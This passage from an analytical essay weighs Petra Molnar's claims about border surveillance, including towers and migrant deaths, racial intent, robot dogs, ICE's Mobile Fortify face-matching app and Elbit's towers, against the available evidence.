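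About a quarter of the mapped deaths happened within range of a known tower. This doesn't show that towers cause deaths, because CBP puts towers where it expects people to cross, so there would be deaths nearby even if the towers saved lives. Measuring the effect would require comparing the change in deaths per crossing after a tower went up with the change over the same period on a similar stretch of border that had none.

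The investigation is better evidence against the claim that towers rescue people. Agents said the software mistook groups of people for cattle, and that there were too few agents to answer every alert. Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident nearby doesn't mean a tower missed anyone. Outsiders can't check this, because the Border Patrol doesn't disclose which alerts came in around a death and keeps footage only when there is an internal investigation, so nobody can tell whether agents saw Morales and failed to come or never saw him.

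The Arizona study examines deaths among people who went out of their way to avoid the towers, while the tower investigation examines deaths where a camera could have found the person. *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports at least 138 such deaths over four years in the Otay Mountain Wilderness near San Diego, more than half of them in places with a clear line of sight. The same network could drive some people into more dangerous terrain and fail to help others who stay in view.

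### Border necrotechnics and the claim about race

Molnar calls this "border necrotechnics," a term she adapts from the Cameroonian political theorist Achille Mbembe. His "necropolitics" is a sovereign's power to expose some populations to death and confine them to conditions in which they are barely alive. In her 2026 essay, Molnar argues that technology changes how states use this power. Killing once required a visible decision, such as an order to shoot, but now people can be flagged as risks by a database or driven into the desert by sensors without any single official having killed them. The essay begins with Sumaya Mohammadi, a 28-year-old Afghan who died in the Evros region of Greece. Molnar says cameras and drones push people there into deadly terrain, and officials can then record each death as an accident of geography.

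Molnar takes two ideas from E. Tendayi Achiume, a legal scholar and former UN special rapporteur on racism. The first is that law and technology can maintain racial hierarchy without mentioning race. The second is about what rich countries owe. Achiume argues that colonialism continues in a different form, so people from formerly colonised countries belong to a shared political order and have a claim to move within it.

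Molnar concludes that racial logic is "the key organizing principle of the digital border itself". The unequal effects are easy to show. Visa rules openly sort people by nationality, and the people who cross deserts or seas are mostly those who can't get a visa. Canada tried its visa-sorting software first on applicants from China and India. But nationality, wealth and race overlap, and Canada may have started with those countries because they send so many applications. Isolating race would require comparing people of similar means and prospects from countries with different racial majorities. Molnar instead argues from history, tracing today's biometrics to the registration of colonised peoples. That origin makes a racial purpose more credible, but officials may now use biometrics for different reasons than those for which they were first adopted.

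The best evidence about intent concerns danger, not race. Boyce and Chambers (2021), in *The corral apparatus*, cite public statements and archival documents in which US officials said repeatedly that they meant barriers and surveillance to funnel people onto remote and difficult routes. The suffering was supposed to discourage others. But Boyce and Chambers say the government's ultimate objective "is not to kill people, but to manipulate their behavior". A government that knowingly makes a journey more dangerous shares responsibility for the deaths that follow, even if it would prefer that nobody set out.

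### Broken, or working as designed

Molnar told the Weizenbaum Institute in 2024 that the technology "often doesn't actually work". In 2026 she wrote that the deaths are the system "actually working as designed". The statements are compatible if the first is about the devices and the second is about border policy, since a device can fail at its advertised task while the policy achieves its aims.

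Someone walking through the desert can't know whether the camera on a surveillance tower is broken, or whether its software will mistake them for a cow, so they make the detour anyway. Molnar described this effect to Computer Weekly as a performance of surveillance, powerful "even if it's not really there". The towers do break down. Government Technology (2026) mentions a leaked memo on their inefficiencies, which an official attributed to outdated equipment and unfinished repairs.

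This reading risks making the theory impossible to refute. If a working tower shows the system's power and a broken one shows that it is theatre, no result could count against the claim. Naming the system's aim beforehand would avoid this problem. The main documented aim of US border policy is to deter people from coming, but Molnar says that surveillance does not deter them and that they keep arriving by worse routes. By her own account, then, the policy fails at that aim. "Working as designed" has to refer to something else, such as reassuring voters or spreading the blame, and she has much less evidence that anyone designed the system for that. CBP's own aims are also hard to identify. *A $10 Million Scarecrow* reported in 2021 that, after 15 years, the agency had still not worked out how to measure success.

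### Remedies

In 2020 Molnar proposed halting automated migration systems until they pass human rights assessments. She also proposed a freeze on buying new ones, a public register, an independent oversight body, and a say for affected people in whether to use such tools. By 2024 she was discussing lawsuits to win a moratorium or a ban. She pointed to American cities that had banned facial recognition, though she thought local bans would not be enough. In 2026 she still wants to end the trade-secret protections that let vendors hide their error rates, but she no longer expects reform alone to succeed. Drawing on Achiume, she now presents migration as a partial repayment of colonial debts.

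That last step changes what counts as a good tool. If people have a right to enter as reparation, software that excludes them accurately is no better than software that makes mistakes, and may be worse. Someone who thinks states may fairly decide whom to admit will instead want accurate tools whose decisions people can appeal, so measuring error rates can't settle the disagreement.

There are practical reasons to regulate these technologies rather than ban them, even for readers who share many of Molnar's worries. If a visa program is switched off, an officer decides the application instead, and officers' discretion and possible prejudice were part of her original complaint. Taking down the towers would leave the fences and patrols that were already driving people into the desert before the towers came, and would remove any chance of a camera leading to a rescue. Rescue drones and audits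 of officials, both of which she favours, would also need rules. Some useful rules would be simple, such as a duty to keep the alert log and footage after every death near a tower. Those records would show whether anyone had seen the person, which the journalists could not find out.

Such rules depend on governments to adopt them and then enforce them against themselves. In October 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, dissolved its central office for overseeing major spending programmes. CBP plans to spend $1 billion on nearly 1,500 more towers by 2034, and the law now requires all of them to have AI.

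## Whether border technology spreads to wider use

Molnar told the Texas Observer that border technology "doesn't just stay at the border". In her account, agencies first develop and use much of it for border purposes, people get used to it, and police and others then find new uses for it. If she is right, citizens have a self-interested reason to care how migrants and visa applicants are treated. EFF, an American digital-rights group, similarly calls the borderlands a "testing ground and entry point" through which military surveillance reaches local police and then the rest of the country.

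Proving that a technology spread from the border means establishing three things:

1. Agencies used it at the border before anyone used it elsewhere.
2. The same system or the same data then moved. A similar product from another company doesn't count.
3. Border use made the later use more likely, for example by lowering its cost, supplying its data or wearing down opposition.

The causal claim is the hardest to prove, because the later user might have bought the tool anyway.

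### Robot dogs

Molnar's main example is the robot dog. According to EFF, the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security announced on 1 February 2022 that robot dogs from the company Ghost Robotics were "one step closer" to deployment on the Mexican border. CBS News' *U.S. tests "robot dogs" to patrol southern border* describes a 100-pound machine that could climb stairs and steep hills. The department trained it in Lorton, Virginia, then tested it in El Paso, Texas, on tasks that included simulated sentry duty in the desert. Molnar told the Texas Observer that a year after the announcement, New York's police "proudly unveiled" robot dogs for the city's streets.

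New York's police already had a robot dog in December 2020. It was a Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, and the department sent it to an apparent hostage situation in the Bronx (Pusic and Garon, 2024, *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing*). The police also took the robot into a public housing building, which caused a backlash, according to the New York politics magazine City & State (2023). The department ended the contract in April 2021, nine months before the DHS announcement. Mayor Eric Adams brought the robot back on 11 April 2023 (Matthews, 2023, *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called ‘creepy’*).

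Molnar knew about the earlier trial. *Robo Dogs and Refugees*, her 2022 article with Todd Miller, notes that police in Honolulu and New York had already used robot dogs. In her April 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press, she describes New York as "re-introducing" them in 2023, though she gives the month as May. Her account to the Texas Observer omits the earlier police use, which counts against her argument.

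In Molnar's favour, the DHS trial came out of a partnership with Ghost Robotics that had lasted more than two years, so the work probably began before New York got its first robot. But New York didn't need anything from the border project. Its robot was Spot, made by Ghost Robotics' competitor Boston Dynamics, which had been selling it since 2019, mainly for factories and inspections. Both companies' machines have military roots. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for BigDog, Boston Dynamics' first four-legged prototype, in 2005, and Molnar and Miller write that Ghost Robotics' machines were originally for combat and tactical training.

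The border announcement might still have made it easier for New York to bring the robot back, but Adams said the city had backed down earlier because "a few loud people were opposed to it", and that he didn't operate that way. A new mayor who cared less about the criticism is enough to explain the change.

More than five years after a Spot went to the Bronx, the robot has moved from city policing towards the border. In August 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States, published a notice that it planned to spend up to $2 million on the robots. *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the notice mentioned border security. *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that ICE had a contract by late September and that the possible uses included searching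 tunnels at the south-western border.

The Ghost Robotics machines may hardly have reached the border. Molnar writes in the 2026 essay that search-and-rescue groups she works with in Arizona and Texas have not seen the robots crossing the Sonoran Desert. The groups told her the robots don't seem to be in wide use, though she adds that they could be there unseen.

In the same essay, she argues that the robots also matter as spectacle. She draws on the scholar Nicholas De Genova, who argues that border enforcement is a show that makes migrants' "illegality" look like a plain fact. Publicity about a machine made for combat suggests that the people it would chase are dangerous, which links immigration to national security and makes harsher measures seem natural. The robots, which Molnar calls "tools of misdirection", also draw attention away from visa-sorting software and biometric registration,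 and a law aimed only at the robots would not affect those systems.

This argument fits the facts better than the claim that border technology spreads to wider use, because a robot can attract publicity even if it never leaves its test site. But Molnar doesn't show that a robot made anyone pay less attention to visa software. Coverage of robot dogs could also lead readers to the duller systems, as her own essay does.

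### Face matching on city streets

Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints, is one of those duller systems, and it is much stronger evidence of spread than the robots are. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025, using leaked emails, in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial copy of the department's list of AI systems, gives 20 May 2025 as the date the app first went into operation.

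An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app sends the photo to the Traveler Verification Service, which the border agency CBP uses to check people entering and leaving the country. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database, according to a DHS document summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. After a match, the officer sees the person's biographical details and whether they are under a deportation order.

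Border use came first, since CBP announced face recognition at ports of entry in 2018. ICE uses the same system. CBP still owns and runs the matching software, which the Japanese company NEC supplies, and the app only displays the results to ICE. The trade publication Biometric Update describes CBP's traveller checks as "shared backend infrastructure" for immigration enforcement.

There is also good evidence that the border program caused this wider use. It supplied the data and a working search system, so ICE needed little more than an app. ICE could have obtained face recognition elsewhere, and in September 2025 it did sign a separate contract with Clearview AI, but no company could have sold it the government's photographs of travellers.

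CBP had been matching faces for years before ICE officers could do it from their phones, so the timing still needs explaining. The tracking project cites a WIRED investigation which found that DHS approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. The Trump administration's deportation campaign created the demand for it. Weaker oversight and an existing database explain the spread better than Molnar's expectation that border technology spreads because people get used to it. There is little sign that people have got used to this app. ICE doesn't let them decline a scan, and within months of the app's exposure, nine senators asked the agency to stop using it.

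The app affects citizens as well. A DHS document allows officers to use it on anyone "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", and the government keeps the photos for 15 years even when they match nobody. ICE had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026. Federal agents have used it on American protesters, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026) describes a citizen in Minneapolis who was following ICE agents to observe them when one addressed her by name. DHS wouldn't say whether the agent had used face recognition.

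Moving the search from a passport desk to the street also makes errors more likely. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in every ten million comparisons, checking a traveller against their passport photo would almost never produce a false match, but comparing one face with 1.2 billion photos of other people would produce about 120. The app may search only part of the collection, which would produce fewer false matches. Engineers can also reduce them by requiring a closer match, but the software then misses more people who are in the database.

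The government's main defence is that officers need to know whom they have stopped. ICE told its staff to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". DHS also wrote in a privacy analysis of a similar app for local police that officers don't know someone's citizenship when they first meet them, according to Biometric Update. This argument has some merit, since a correct match could spare a citizen hours in detention. DHS has been less open about how it uses the technology, saying only that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

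The defence depends on the app being accurate and on officers treating a match with caution. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that the app has made mistakes, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats say that officers were using it in the field while it was in beta testing. In a November 2025 letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition objected that ICE was treating a match as definitive proof of immigration status. The most recent DHS policy known to the coalition did not allow a face match to be the "sole basis" for enforcement.

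The plans for local police make it harder to argue that all this is still immigration control, only further inland. In November 2025 CBP launched a face-matching app for police who help ICE under formal agreements, and withdrew it the next month. Cox reports that ICE now plans to offer another app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. The police would use it for immigration checks, but the same officers also deal with traffic stops and burglaries.

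Data can also flow back to the border. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses court records from Maine to show how CBP can use ICE's files on individuals in its screening. A record that ICE makes about someone in an American city could therefore affect how CBP screens them at an airport.

### Elbit's towers and the "Palestine laboratory"

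Molnar also told the Texas Observer that Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, tried out its surveillance towers in Palestine before building them in the Sonoran Desert. If that is right, the technology was used under a military occupation before it reached the American border. This would support the line in her article with Miller that "Each new place becomes a testing ground for the next one", but it wouldn't show that border technology moves on to city streets.

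Molnar gives no contract, model or date for the towers. Showing that the same system moved would require evidence that the Arizona towers use the cameras, radar or software that Elbit had used in the Palestinian territories. CBP's reasons for choosing the company would also be needed to show that the earlier use mattered. Elbit's experience in the territories could plausibly have helped it win the work, but Molnar's statement alone doesn't establish that it did.

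Border surveillance can also reach citizens even if the technology stays in the border region. Rosenthal (2026), in *What AI surveillance sees in the Borderlands*, recalls an open house at the Border Patrol station in Marfa, Texas, 60 miles north of the Rio Grande. An agent demonstrating a new camera panned across the neighbourhood, and Rosenthal's house appeared on the screen. The agent said the Border Patrol did not generally look into homes. DHS doesn't class its autonomous towers as a "rights-impacting" use of AI because they detect people but don't identify them. EFF replies that the towers can take high-resolution images, which the government could analyse later.

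Antony Loewenstein, an Australian journalist, makes the wider argument about Israel in his book *The Palestine Laboratory*. *The Palestine Laboratory and Gaza* (Loewenstein, 2023), an excerpt with a new introduction, describes people in Gaza as guinea pigs for Israeli drones, surveillance equipment and "smart" fences. In his account, companies use their products on Palestinians under occupation, which helps them sell those products abroad as "battle-tested". Foreign governments buy the equipment, but he thinks they are also attracted by how Israel controls Palestinians and gets away with it. A Transnational Institute essay applies his argument to borders, where governments can cite fear of being "overrun" by migrants to justify the same purchases.

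When a product is sold as "battle-tested", the buyer mostly learns that an army has used it. To judge how well it works, the buyer would also need to know what the army measured, how often the product failed and what happened without it. A fence sensor that worked in Gaza might do badly in Arizona, where the terrain is different and the distances are much longer.

Loewenstein himself gives a reason for doubt. Israel finished a $1.11 billion high-tech barrier around Gaza in late 2021, and Hamas attacked across it on 7 October 2023. He blames "technical hubris", meaning Israel's belief that expensive technology would keep it safe. The failure makes the phrase look much more like a sales claim than a test result, but it doesn't refute his argument about marketing, because a company can profit from a reputation its product hasn't earned. Sales figures from before and after the attack would help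 show how much buyers care about performance.

Rhys Machold criticized the laboratory metaphor in 2018, five years before Loewenstein's book came out. *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* accepts that the metaphor has produced "powerful insights" but argues that it has analytical limits and is less effective as criticism than its users suppose. Machold argues that critics who call Palestine/Israel a laboratory reinforce misleading ideas at the core of the settler-colonial project they oppose. One of these is probably the idea that Israel has unmatched expertise in security, since critics who condemn a weapon because Israel perfected it on Palestinians also tell potential buyers that it works.

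Machold's criticism applies to Molnar when she says that companies tested products in Palestine and then exported them, because she too can present a sales pitch as fact. The criticism is weaker against her central claim, which is about weak rules rather than the quality of the products. She also often says that border technology doesn't work, which contradicts the sales pitch. The metaphor also risks making exports look automatic, because an account that starts in Palestine can easily leave out the officials who decide to buy the products. Elbit could not put towers in Arizona until American officials had decided they wanted towers and chosen a supplier.

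### Shared suppliers

Much of what Molnar describes has a simpler explanation. Armies, police forces and border agencies want similar things, such as seeing in the dark or keeping staff out of danger, and the same companies sell to all of them. A new product may therefore appear in several places within a few years without one buyer influencing another. Axios' *Robo dogs and AI inspectors might be coming to the border* (2023) describes defence contractors and technology firms racing for the billions that CBP was about to spend. Many of these firms also sell to other markets.

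Robot dogs fit this explanation well. The drug company Merck, the oil company BP, police departments and the Secret Service have all used the robot dog Spot. ICE planned to buy it through a simplified procedure for off-the-shelf goods, in a record that lists the robots as general-purpose machinery, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). Because the robot is already on the market, an agency doesn't need it to be tested at the border first.

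Shared suppliers explain Mobile Fortify much less well. NEC could sell face-matching software to any police force, but the government took the traveller photographs during its own checks. A common market also doesn't explain EFF's example of CBP flying drones over a protest in Minneapolis, because CBP already had the drones.

Border funding may also spread technology that agencies never tested at the border. EFF notes that police and sheriffs in border communities often accept federal money to buy equipment in the name of border security. A sheriff might use such a grant to buy licence-plate readers that other towns already have, and then use them mostly on local drivers. Molnar would then be right that the border helped spread the technology, but wrong that it was used there first. To check how common this is, researchers would need to compare when similar counties with and without border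 grants bought the same equipment.
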